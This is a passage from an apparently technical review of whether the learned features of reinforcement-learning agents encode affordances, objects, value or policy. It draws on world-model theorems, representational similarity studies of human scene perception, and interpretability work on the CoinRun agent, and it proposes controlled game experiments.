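The entries of ψ are the successor features. Each is the expected discounted total of one feature if the agent takes action *a* and then follows its policy. When the task changes but the surroundings don't, the agent can keep φ, replace only *w*, and evaluate its old policy on the new task without relearning what the policy leads to.

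In the game, φ could count coins, jumps, gems and deaths, with weights (1, −0.2, 0, 0). Walking into a saw gives ψ = (0, 0, 0, 1), which is worth 0. Walking into a crate and jumping on the next step gives (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0), worth 0.72. Walking onto the gem gives (0.9, 0, 1, 0) and walking onto the floor gives (0.9, 0, 0, 0), both worth 0.9. The gem and the floor now have different ψ, which bisimulation did not require, but only because we included gems in φ. Coins and jumps alone describe the reward equally well, so a network that learned φ by predicting reward would not need to count anything else.

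Zhu, Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Semantic Planning using Deep Successor Representations*, trained a network of this kind in ten simulated kitchens. The agent saw camera images and chose among about 80 actions, such as opening the fridge or picking up a mug. It had to discover the simulator's rules, such as that nothing can be put into a closed fridge. In one run, the agent acted at random for 10,000 episodes and received +1 for every action that worked and −1 for every action that failed. The learned features φ(s, a) then formed separate clusters for feasible and infeasible actions, even where the images were nearly identical. The network's predicted rewards distinguished the two with an ROC-AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen feasible action scored higher than a randomly chosen infeasible one 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

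This was an early demonstration that a network can learn from images which actions a scene affords. But the reward in that run depended only on whether an action was feasible, so we can't tell from the result whether the network encoded affordances or reward. In the ordinary household tasks, where most of the reward came from finishing the task, Zhu and colleagues found that a standard reinforcement learning agent failed to filter out unnecessary actions. Networks that imitated a planner attempted far fewer actions that failed.

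They also took a network trained to find a bowl and retrained only *w* to make it find lettuce, an egg, a container or an apple. It learned much faster than a network trained from scratch, so the features left unchanged were evidently useful for finding more than bowls. But the transfer was easy, because the agent searched the kitchen in the same fixed order for every object.

### Must a capable agent model its world?

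An agent with several goals has to keep more distinctions than an agent with one. If the game sometimes came with the instruction "take the gem", an agent could not succeed while treating the gem as floor. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025). If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals with many stages, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct how its environment works.

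The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to find out how often a jump succeeds. We ask the agent to attempt it 100 times and to commit itself beforehand, with its first action, either to at most *k* successes or to more than *k*. A competent agent commits to the likelier outcome. We repeat the question for different values of *k* and note where the agent switches. If it switches at around 90, a jump succeeds about nine times in ten. More precisely, suppose that for every goal of up to *n* stages the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The estimate of a transition probability P is then off by at most

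√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P at 0.9 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 for goals of 11 stages and 0.045 for goals of 101. But Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal at all goals that concern only the next step even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

Their theorem assumes an agent that sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and requires competence at fewer goals. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), good performance on goals that involve a particular transition guarantees an accurate model of that transition, even if the agent performs poorly on other goals.

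Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* that an agent which does well at long tasks built from afforded actions must encode a partial model that covers those actions. Some of these affordances hold across tasks. A robot arm can pick up an uncovered red block whether its job is to build a tower or to clear the table. The theorem is the closest that theory comes to predicting that learned features encode affordances, but it concerns the information in a policy, which the network could store in any form. Richens and colleagues likewise caution that their theorem shows that a model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

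*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows how to calculate how much worse an agent does when its memory treats different situations as the same. Suppose an enemy blocks the way at two moments in CoinRun, and the images are identical. In one, the agent has already seen a saw behind the enemy; in the other, there is no saw. The agent would survive walking on with probability 0.1 if the saw is there and 0.9 if it isn't, and it must bet on whether it would survive. An agent whose memory merges the two moments makes the same bet in both, so it bets wrongly in one. A wrong bet wins with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, a shortfall of 89%, so the average shortfall over the two moments is 44%. If such cases make up a tenth of a test, an agent that merges them all falls short by at least 4.4% on average, so any agent that does better must distinguish some of them.

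As Nayebi points out, the argument applies only to distinctions that the tasks test. An agent may merge two situations if none of its goals depends on the difference.

Much less follows for an agent with a single reward. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves that an observer who knows nothing about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions gains exactly *n* log *m* bits of information about it by learning which policy is optimal. With seven states and two actions, that is 7 bits about an environment that takes 84 independent probabilities to describe. Those bits specify which of the two actions is better in each state, and a pure policy code contains that much.

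The CoinRun agent has only one reward, so the theorems about many goals do not apply to it. But its levels vary, and according to the diversity hypothesis, that variety makes interpretable features arise.

### What a network may drop and what it does drop

The rules for merging specify which distinctions an agent can lose without losing reward, but gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, need not remove them. Saws and lava differ in colour, and the first layer of a network will almost certainly respond to the difference. The reward does not penalise later layers for passing it on. Nayebi proves that two successful agents make the same distinctions, but only on the assumption that neither keeps any that the tests do not require. A network may also never learn a distinction that bisimulation requires, such as that between a crate and a saw when the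 crate's value is only 0.007 higher.

The theories also don't identify a particular layer. The output of a perfect actor-critic network has to separate the game's four groups, so each earlier layer must carry at least enough information for that, but it may carry any amount more. An abstraction also describes a whole layer, whereas a feature is one direction within it. Some channels in a layer can distinguish saws from lava while another responds equally to both. That channel would be a good candidate for an affordance feature, even though the layer as a whole still distinguishes the two.

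Researchers who want a particular abstraction often train for it directly. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) adds an objective that makes the network predict its next observation as well as its reward, so that its features satisfy the bisimulation condition. This suggests that the researchers did not expect reward alone to produce such features.

*Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, a 2026 conference paper, tests what a network learns from reward alone, using a simulated jet engine. The engine has two hidden properties, slow wear and a layer of dirt that masks the wear and that maintenance can clear. One network learned through PPO, a common actor-critic algorithm, and another learned by predicting its own observations. The PPO network tracked the dirt, which its policy had to react to, and discarded the wear. The predictive network recovered the wear better and was insensitive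 to the dirt. This fits the idea that reward preserves what the policy needs, but the result comes from one simulator and one choice of reward.

The experimenters first trained a third network on prediction, then froze its features and trained a policy on top of them with PPO. This network matched ordinary PPO on the default reward and retained more information about the wear, so ordinary PPO could have kept the information it discarded without earning less reward.

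## How can affordance coding be told apart from object coding?

Object types and affordances usually vary together in photographs, as they do in CoinRun. A channel that responds to lakes, for example, could be detecting either water or a place to swim. To tell which, researchers need scenes in which an object has a different affordance from usual, such as a frozen lake that people can walk on, or statistical methods that account for the overlap. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they ask whether the human visual system registers what people can do in a scene or only what is in it.

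### Comparing similarities

A brain scan and a network layer each represent a picture as a list of numbers, but the entries in the two lists do not correspond. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares which pictures have similar lists in each system.

The researcher first describes each picture as a list of numbers, which can be a layer's activations, the activity at many points in a brain region, or labels that people gave. The researcher then calculates how much the lists differ for each pair of pictures, often as 1 minus their correlation. These differences form a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). Finally, the researcher correlates one RDM with another.

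Suppose the pictures show a corridor, a forest path, an indoor pool and a lake. If we group them by objects, the corridor goes with the pool, because both have walls and lamps, and the path goes with the lake, because both have trees. If we group them by affordances, the corridor goes with the path, where people can walk, and the pool goes with the lake, where they can swim. The last column gives invented figures for a network layer.

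| Pair | Difference in objects | Difference in affordances | Difference in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor and path | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Corridor and lake | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Corridor and pool | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Path and lake | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Path and pool | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Pool and lake | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The layer's column has a correlation of 0.85 with the affordance column and 0 with the object column. If the pictures had been two corridors and two lakes, the object and affordance columns would have been identical, so no layer could have matched one better than the other.

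Real pictures usually fall between these extremes, so researchers divide up the variance that the descriptions explain. They predict the brain's RDM from each description alone and then from both together. Suppose affordances alone explain 9% of the variance, objects alone 8%, and both together 10%. Then

unique to affordances = both − objects alone = 10 − 8 = 2,

unique to objects = both − affordances alone = 10 − 9 = 1,

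shared = affordances alone + objects alone − both = 9 + 8 − 10 = 7.

Either description could account for the shared 7 points, so the method cannot assign them to one or the other. Like a probe, RSA can detect information in a system but cannot show whether the system uses it.

### Paths through rooms

Bonner and Epstein (2018), in *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes*, studied where people can walk. They asked one group of people to draw the paths they would take through 50 photographed indoor scenes, starting from the bottom centre of each photograph. For each photograph, they measured how often the paths went in each direction, in one-degree steps. They then built the affordance representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) from the differences between the photographs' direction profiles.

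Other people had viewed the photographs for 1.5 seconds each while in a brain scanner, and pressed a button whenever they saw a bathroom. The affordance RDM matched their brain activity best in the occipital place area (OPA), a region near the back of the brain that responds more to scenes than to objects or faces. It also matched activity in another scene region, the parahippocampal place area (PPA), but not in early visual cortex, where the cortex begins to process images.

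Bonner and Epstein also ran the photographs through an eight-layer network that other researchers had trained to name types of scene, such as kitchens. The network's match with the affordance RDM grew through the early layers, peaked at the fifth and declined in the last three, which lead to the category labels. The fifth layer also matched the OPA best, and could account for over half of the OPA variance that the drawn paths explained. The network's features carried information about where a person could walk, even though it had not been trained to navigate.

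Bonner and Epstein examined those features by picking 50 informative units from the fifth layer and covering small patches of each photograph to see which parts the units depended on. Many units responded to places where a wall meets the floor, and others to unbroken stretches of floor or wall, or to doorways. The same 50 units could also sort photographs of natural landscapes by how easily people could move through them, better than almost any random set of 50 units from that layer.

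A unit that detects where walls meet floors would help anyone looking for a way out, but it may respond only to appearance. It would probably also respond to a corner painted on a flat screen. The experiment therefore shows only that the network had visual features from which a later stage could work out affordances, not that the network coded affordances itself.

The result may also depend on the particular rooms used. Silson (2026), in *Navigational affordances emerge stably with brief stimulus exposure*, points out that they were all indoor scenes with clear exits and may have had similar floors. Similar floors would matter because a narrow band near the bottom of the image preserved about 70% of the variance that the network explained in the OPA. Zamboni, Lowndes and colleagues (2026), in *Early spatiotemporal dynamics of navigational affordance coding in the dorsal visual cortex*, repeated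 the scan with 14 people and again found a match in the OPA, but the strongest match was in the part of early visual cortex that represents the lower half of the visual field. Some of what looks like affordance coding may therefore be a response to simple visual features near the floor.

### Functions of places

Groen, Greene and colleagues (2018), in *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity*, tried to reduce the overlap before scanning anyone. They described scenes by the actions people said one could perform there (functions), by the objects people listed, and by the features in a late layer of a network trained to name objects. They drew 10,000 random sets of 30 scene categories, noted the lowest correlations among the three resulting RDMs, and then kept drawing until they found a set with even lower correlations, between 0.23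 and 0.26.

Twenty people in a scanner viewed each of these scenes for half a second while doing an unrelated task. On another day, they arranged the photographs on a screen by similarity, using any criteria they liked. For each of the three descriptions, the table gives the variance that only that description explained, as a percentage of the total variance explained by all three together.

| What the descriptions had to explain | Functions | Network features | Objects |
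|---|---|---|---|
| People's arrangements | 37.6% | 29.0% | 1.4% |
| Activity in the PPA | 0.3% | 71.1% | 5.3% |
| Activity in the OPA | 2.6% | 68.9% | 2.3% |

People evidently used functions when they judged similarity, but functions added almost nothing to the explanation of activity in the two scene regions. The list of objects also added little, so these regions seemed to reflect visual features more than named objects. In a second experiment, eight people silently named each scene in the scanner, and functions still added very little.

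Functions matched activity in some regions outside the scene areas. But most of the scenes that stood out in those regions showed people doing things, so Groen and colleagues suggest that the regions may have responded to bodies or movement. Pictures of places where people can play sports often include players, so a region that detects players will appear to detect the affordance.

### Why the 2018 results differ

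Bartnik and Groen (2023), in *Humans and CNNs see differently*, suggest that the two studies' results differ because the studies sampled different actions and environments and measured affordances differently. Bonner and Epstein used drawn paths to measure the directions in which people could walk through similar rooms. Groen and colleagues measured everything people could do in many kinds of places, and these functions fell into groups such as sports and transportation. Two offices with doors on opposite sides differ greatly on the first measure but hardly at all on the second. A brain region that encodes where the exits are would therefore match the drawn paths but not the functions.

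The two studies also used different statistics. Bonner and Epstein treated the overlap between paths and network features as evidence that the network could explain affordance-related activity, while Groen and colleagues looked for what functions explained beyond the network features. Suppose we replace objects with network features in the worked example above, where affordances explain 9 points. Bonner and Epstein's measure is then the 7 points shared with network features, and Groen and colleagues' measure is the other 2. A brain region that got all its affordance information from visual layout could produce both results.

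The variety of scenes is probably a better explanation than the networks' training. Groen and colleagues found that a network trained on objects and one trained on scenes matched the scene regions about equally well. In *Human and Deep Neural Network Alignment in Navigational Affordance Perception*, people drew paths through varied indoor and outdoor scenes. Network features matched those paths poorly and matched the objects in the scenes much better. People coped well with the mixed scenes in Silson's experiment. The paths they drew after a 132-millisecond glimpse were already similar to those drawn without a time limit.

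### Six ways of moving

Bartnik, Sartzetaki and colleagues (2025), in *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior*, used a measure between these two. They asked whether a person could walk, cycle, drive, swim, boat or climb in each scene. According to Bartnik and Groen's early report on the project, the 231 photographs were split equally among indoor, natural outdoor and built outdoor scenes and had no prominent objects, people or animals. That removes the problem with the sports players. About 22 people labelled each photograph for each property, and each scene was described by the share of them who considered each action possible.

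In this set, affordances and objects were fairly distinct. The affordance RDM's correlations with the RDMs for objects, materials, scene category and global properties averaged 0.30, while the correlations among those four averaged 0.61. Bartnik, Vukšić and colleagues (2024) also found in *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* that the other properties together explained only about 20% of the variance in the action labels. They scanned 20 people, who viewed 90 of the photographs while naming possible actions, naming objects or doing an unrelated task.

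The 2025 paper reports that activity in the scene regions represented the six actions independently of objects, materials, scene category and global properties, whichever task people were doing. The 2024 abstract, by contrast, had called the representations task-dependent. The networks, which other researchers had trained on object recognition, scene recognition or other visual tasks, matched affordances less well than they matched objects. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* found a similar gap for pictures of objects. Networks reproduced the way human visual cortex separates animate from inanimate things, but not the way it arranges objects by action.

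*Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025), a follow-up, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp and measures timing much better than a scanner. It found that affordances made their own contribution to brain responses within 200 milliseconds, at different times from objects and simple image properties. If the affordance labels had merely redescribed the objects, the contributions of affordances and objects should have appeared at the same time. The networks matched the early responses well, but simple image properties explained most of the match.

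Bartnik, Sartzetaki and colleagues also trained networks directly on the affordance labels. This brought the networks closer to human judgements, as did using language descriptions centred on affordances, but no network matched people fully. According to the University of Amsterdam's account of the study, the networks' internal patterns still did not match those in the brain. Networks can therefore give roughly human answers about affordances without representing scenes as the brain does.

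These results give little evidence about whether reinforcement learning produces affordance features. An image classifier isn't penalized for ignoring what people can do in a place if it gets the label right, but an agent that ignores what it can do may lose reward. The improvement from affordance labels fits the idea that a network keeps the distinctions its training requires, but it isn't evidence that affordance features would arise without those labels.

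### Five tests for a trained agent

Someone who studies an agent in a simulator can vary affordances independently of objects by changing the rules, so they don't have to search for photographs that separate the two. The tests below use the row-of-cells game again, where saws and lava kill, each jump reduces the reward by 0.2, and gems give no reward. Each entry shows whether a channel with the given coding would be expected to respond differently after the change.

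| Test | Change to the game | Object coding | Affordance coding | Value coding | Policy coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same function, new look | Lava replaces a saw | differs | same | same | same |
| Same look, changed function | A lamp shows that the saws are switched off and harmless | same | differs | differs | differs |
| Same scene, changed body | The agent can no longer pick up gems and walks past them | same | differs | same | same |
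| Same dynamics, changed reward | Taking a gem costs 0.5 | same | same | differs | differs |
| Same object, changed state | The agent now has the key to a door that leads to an empty room | same | differs | same | same |

Replacing a saw with lava can rule out object coding if the agent encountered both in training. An agent that had never encountered lava would not have learned that it kills, and a feature could fail to respond to it for that reason alone.

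The next test includes a lamp for a similar reason. Without it, a lethal saw and a harmless one would produce identical images, and a network with no memory would have to respond identically to both, whatever its coding. Turning the saws off raises the best return from 0.8 to 0.9 and changes the best move from jumping to walking. The test can therefore distinguish object coding from the other three, but not those three from one another.

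Changing the body can isolate affordance coding if the lost ability has no effect on reward. An agent that can no longer pick up gems still gets 0.9 by walking on to the coin. If it could no longer jump, the value of facing a saw would fall from 0.8 to 0, so value and policy coding would also predict a difference. A saw still kills on contact when the agent can't jump, so the researcher must state in advance which effect the channel is supposed to encode. The agent must also be able to tell which body it has, for example because it trained with several bodies and can see which one it is using.

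Some evidence of this kind comes from people. Neuroscience News' *Visually Navigating on Foot Uses a Unique Brain Region* describes a small study in which the occipital place area (OPA) was active when people navigated by walking but not by crawling. This suggests the region's response depends on how a person moves, though crawling also changes what the person sees.

Changing the reward separates affordance coding from value and policy coding. With a penalty of 0.5 for taking a gem, walking onto it returns 0.4 and jumping returns 0.8, so the agent should jump. With a penalty of only 0.05, walking returns 0.85 and is still better than jumping, so a value channel's response should change slightly and a policy channel's should stay the same. The agent should receive an input that indicates which reward applies, because retraining it on the new reward could alter the features under test.

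A person's goals do seem to affect brain activity related to affordances, which would not happen if that activity were a pure affordance code. *Where do I go?* describes a decoder that could tell from EEG recordings which doors in a scene were open, with 36% accuracy compared with 14% for guessing. The experimenters then applied it to recordings of people who had learned that one door led to a goal, and concluded that this knowledge alters early activity related to affordances. *Stairs as multifunctional spaces* reaches a similar conclusion about people who looked at staircases while thinking of either reading a book or meeting friends.

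The door test changes an affordance while the door looks the same. Having the key lets the agent open the door, but the agent gains nothing by opening it. If there were a coin behind the door, having the key would also change the value of the situation and probably the agent's next move.

Two of the tests for affordance coding require a channel to respond equally to saws and lava, and equally before and after the change of reward. A channel that didn't respond to the scene at all would pass both, so a channel that codes an affordance must also respond differently in at least one test that changes that affordance.

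An agent trained on a single reward may never have learned what it can do with the gem or the locked door, so a channel that fails those tests may still encode other affordances. Researchers can repeat the tests with affordances that affect reward, such as whether the agent can jump over a saw, but it is then harder to rule out that the channel encodes value or policy instead.

If a channel mixes several codings, as many probably will, researchers can build an RDM for each coding across all the test scenes and divide the variance as before. *Action information is integrated into entorhinal representations of conceptual space* used this kind of control on brain scans of people who had learned abstract states linked by actions. Activity in the right entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory and navigation, was more alike for states that allowed similar actions, even after controlling for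 how far apart the states were and which states they led to.

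## What do the features of the CoinRun agent respond to?

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found several readable features in the network of a real CoinRun agent, including a channel that responds to saws. They were not trying to distinguish affordance coding from object coding, and they did not change the game's rules, but their results still rule out some of the possibilities.

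### From the value estimate to the features

Hilton and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for about two billion steps. Its network takes a single 64 by 64 pixel image as input and has no memory, so the game draws the agent's velocity in the top left corner as two grey squares. Five convolutional layers scan the image for local patterns, and fully connected layers then output one value estimate and nine action scores. The trained agent fails about one level in 200.

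Most of the findings concern the third convolutional layer, because the features in the other layers were much harder to interpret. This layer has 32 channels, each with an activation at every position in a grid laid over the image. To find out which activations mattered, the experimenters used integrated gradients to divide the value estimate among them. They call positive contributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news". In one frame, the ten largest contributions made up more than 80% of the total, ignoring signs.

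The next step was to find channels that contributed in similar ways across many frames. Hilton and colleagues sampled a few thousand frames and arranged the attributions in a matrix M, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates M as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries,

M ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a direction in channel space, and W records how strongly each direction is present in each row of M. Since attributions can be negative, they first put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Most of the resulting directions were close to single channels. They labeled each direction by looking at the game patches that activated it most.

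When the layer was reduced to four directions, these responded to saws, coins, enemies moving left, and "agent or enemy moving right". A set of 16 directions, derived from activations instead of attributions, also included ones that responded to the left and right ends of platforms, short and long walls that face left, steps, and the left edges and top left corners of boxes. Some labels were tentative, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

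Selecting features by attribution favours those that affect the value estimate. A channel that responded to something the agent can do but gains nothing from, such as bumping into a harmless wall, would contribute little to that estimate, so the method could easily miss it.

### Deleting a feature

To check that the saw feature did what its label suggested, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights of the next layer so that the feature's direction had no effect on it. In a second copy of the agent, they did the same for the feature for enemies moving left. They also ran the unedited agent with the saws made invisible. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, broken down by what it hit.

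| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the saw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Unedited, with invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly affected the intended failures, and Hilton and colleagues found no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

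Deleting the saw feature increased saw collisions by about 39% as much as making the saws invisible did. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50%, but could not raise it further without damaging other abilities. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting saws.

The edits also help to narrow down what the saw channel encodes. If it encoded "jump now" or bad news in general, deleting it should also have caused more failures at enemies and gaps. If it encoded a broad affordance, such as killing on contact or being something the agent can jump over, deleting it should have caused more failures at enemies, which share both properties. Failures at enemies and gaps did not increase. Other channels might have compensated, but the simplest explanation is that the channel encoded something specific to saws. That could be their appearance or a narrower affordance, such as being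 a stationary object on a platform that kills on contact, which in CoinRun is true only of saws.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only in agents trained on many different game levels. Their diversity hypothesis is that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training environment varies enough at that level. They reason that a feature must be general to be interpretable, and that a network that can memorise its training levels doesn't need general features. They don't expect variety always to produce interpretable features, because it won't produce a feature that the task doesn't need.

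To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then rated eight features from each agent without knowing how many levels it had trained on. The table shows averages over the two agents, and the last column also averages over the two raters.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
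|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each one took. Its value estimate rose smoothly towards the end of each level, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

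The trend is clear, but the ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75% interpretable. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from the value curve, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

CoinRun randomises the layout of its levels, but it has only a handful of visual patterns and a few fixed rules. This could explain why the readable features were in a middle layer that locates objects. The early layers seemed to contain memorised combinations of colours, and the later ones mixed objects together in ways nobody could decipher. If this explanation is right, readable affordance features would appear only in a game where the effects of objects vary too.

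The rating method could also have obscured such features. Raters judged whether a feature consistently focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. A feature that grouped saws with lava might have scored lower on the first criterion because it encoded an affordance.

### Objects or affordances?

Some of the features look like the work of an agent that cares about action. An enemy moving left is approaching an agent that runs right, while one moving right is getting away, so the two call for differently timed jumps. The ends of platforms are hardly objects at all, but they are where the agent has to take off and land. The labelled walls face left and the labelled box edges are on the left, which are the sides that an agent running right will meet. (Hilton and colleagues labelled only 16 directions in a layer of 32 channels, so right-hand edges may have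 been represented somewhere else.)

But a network could detect all of these by appearance. Enemies have several different sprites, but they all leave a white trail, which is enough to identify them, so a channel that responds to every enemy need not group them by what they do. The trail probably also shows the enemy's direction, since the network has to get that from a single frame. Hilton and colleagues describe the layer as recognising objects, and suspect that the agent picks these out by small configurations of pixels.

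The "agent or enemy moving right" channel is harder to reconcile with affordance coding, because it responds to both the agent and something that kills it. Later layers could still use position to tell the two apart, since the agent always appears in the centre of the image. Similarly, the coin channel also responds to the velocity square in the top left corner when the agent is running right at full speed.

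Two of the network's mistakes also suggest that its features respond to appearance. In one, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, raised the value estimate from 95% to 98% for a single frame. In the other, the saw channel responded to the grey-blue agent as it crouched against a mottled background, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. These mistakes are limited evidence, because an affordance detector also has to rely on visual cues and could make similar ones. The infants on the visual cliff misjudged an affordance because they relied on such cues.

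A channel's activation indicates only how strongly it responds. The weights in later layers determine whether that response raises or lowers the value estimate, and so whether the feature is good or bad news. Different later weights could turn the same saw channel into good news. Even in the trained agent, the saw channel sometimes contributed positively to the value estimate at one position and negatively right beside it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations in the game cause this. Coins and long walls, for example, both appear at the end of a level, so the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result.

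*Analyzing Visual Representations in Embodied Navigation Tasks* (2020) also suggests that visual features can be independent of what an agent seeks. It compared agents that learned to navigate to different sets of objects in the same surroundings. Their visual features differed no more than those of agents trained on the same objects from different random starting points.

Because the filters are small, each position in the third layer receives input from a patch of the image only 24 pixels wide. A channel there can detect a saw, but not whether there is a safe landing place 40 pixels further on. Any affordance that depends on the wider scene must therefore be computed in the later layers, where Hilton and colleagues could make little sense of the features.

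### Features in other game agents

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes a similar five-layer network trained on Heist, a game in which the agent collects coloured keys to reach a gem. The experiment kept the maze and the agent's path fixed and changed only the object at the end, which was either one of the keys or the gem. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded in all four cases, but at different strengths. Sparse autoencoders did not find separate features for the different objects either.

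This could be affordance coding, with one set of channels for anything the agent can collect. But it could also be policy coding, since the agent walked to the object in every case. The correlations between the four recordings averaged above 0.93, but they add little evidence because the images were identical except for one object. The first layer contained channels that responded selectively to particular keys or the gem, so this network seems to have detected objects early and then mixed the information.

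Other studies suggest that later layers tend towards policy coding, at least in agents trained with PPO. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks, identical except for their output layers, to navigate a maze. One learned with PPO, and the other was a deep Q-network, which learns the expected return of each action.

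The PPO network gave similar activations to places where the same action was best. The Q-network gave similar activations to places that were equivalent under a symmetry of the maze, such as two mirror-image junctions, even though these could require opposite turns. Equivalent places also have equal value, so the Q-network could have been grouping them by value. In the video game Pong, the PPO network grouped scenes by action most strongly in its later layers. The CoinRun agent also learned with PPO, so its undeciphered later features may group scenes by what the agent is about to do.

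*Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, 2024) sorted the states of PPO agents into eight clusters per game. In Ninja, a game much like CoinRun, one cluster contained approaches to a higher ledge and another approaches to a ledge at the same height or lower. Fifteen people watched clips from two games each and mostly agreed that each cluster showed a consistent skill. The clusters seem to depend on which jump is possible, or on which jump the agent will make, rather than on kinds of object. However, the clustering module was trained together with the agent and passed its results to the policy, and a plot of an ordinary PPO agent's features showed no clear clusters, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent would have organised its features this way without the module.

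Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty in separating affordances from actions. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) applied them to 24 Q-networks that had learned to play Ms. Pac-Man. Between 70% and 85% of the autoencoders' features never became active. One active feature responded to both a power-up in the top right corner and an edible ghost in the upper right. This feature may encode an affordance, since the player can eat both objects, but it also encouraged the agent to move right in both cases. DuPlessie regards it as two concepts that the autoencoder failed to separate.

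An earlier report, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, describes a feature that activated when the player was losing its last life, anywhere on the screen. DuPlessie argues that learning this concept brings no benefit, because no action can matter by then. But a Q-network also has to predict returns, and it should predict no further points once the last life is being lost. The feature may therefore encode value.

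*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sorts shapes into buckets under one of two hidden rules. A circle belongs in bucket 0 under one rule and in bucket 1 under the other, and the agent can find out which rule applies only by trying. One autoencoder feature became active when the agent began a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, a move that succeeded about half the time. The feature therefore tracked what the agent was about to try, not whether it would succeed. However, the autoencoder was trained partly to predict the agent's action scores, which favoured this kind of feature.

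Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, changed an agent's abilities while keeping the object the same. Their PPO agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. They edited recorded states to add or remove the diamond and the pickaxe, excluding states in which the agent had the materials to make the pickaxe. The critic's value estimate was highest when both were present in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing among the four combinations. The critic had evidently learned that a diamond is valuable only to an agent that can mine it.

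A critic's output has to reflect such facts to be accurate, so the result doesn't show how the hidden layers represent them. The output also varied with need, as value coding predicts. Nearby water usually added more to the estimate when the agent was short of both water and health, although water affords drinking either way. Recording hidden channels during the same edits could show whether any responded to the pickaxe but not to thirst.

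The Crafter agent also shows that the label "hazard" can be misleading. In 69% of its games, it died by walking into lava. Dying this way carried no penalty, but losing health did. A lava detector in that agent could have been guiding it towards the lava. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava.

### A change to CoinRun that would decide the matter

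In CoinRun nearly every item has one function, so a detector of saws and a detector of what saws do would give the same output on almost every frame. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary an item's appearance and function separately. Hilton and colleagues did retrain their agent with randomly generated sprites, which changed only the items' appearance, but they did this to improve a technique for visualising features, and it didn't help.

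*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026) changed what things do in CoinRun without changing how they look. In one version, the agent lost 10 points for collecting the coin instead of gaining 10. In another, gusts of wind made many of the agent's jumps fall short. The paper tested an already trained agent on these versions to check whether an attribution method could find the changes. To learn what the agent's features encode, one would instead have to train the agent on several versions, with a visible sign of which rules apply, like the lamp in the row-of-cells game.

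The sign brings its own problem, because a channel might simply respond to the sign. One solution is to make the effect depend on the combination of an item's shape and a coloured mark beside it:

| Item | Red mark | Green mark |
|---|---|---|
| Saw | kills on contact | the agent can land on it |
| Box | the agent can land on it | kills on contact |

Neither shape nor colour alone predicts the effect. A saw detector would respond to both entries in the first row, and a red-mark detector would respond to both entries in the first column. A channel that responded only to the saw with a red mark and the box with a green mark would be grouping items by effect.

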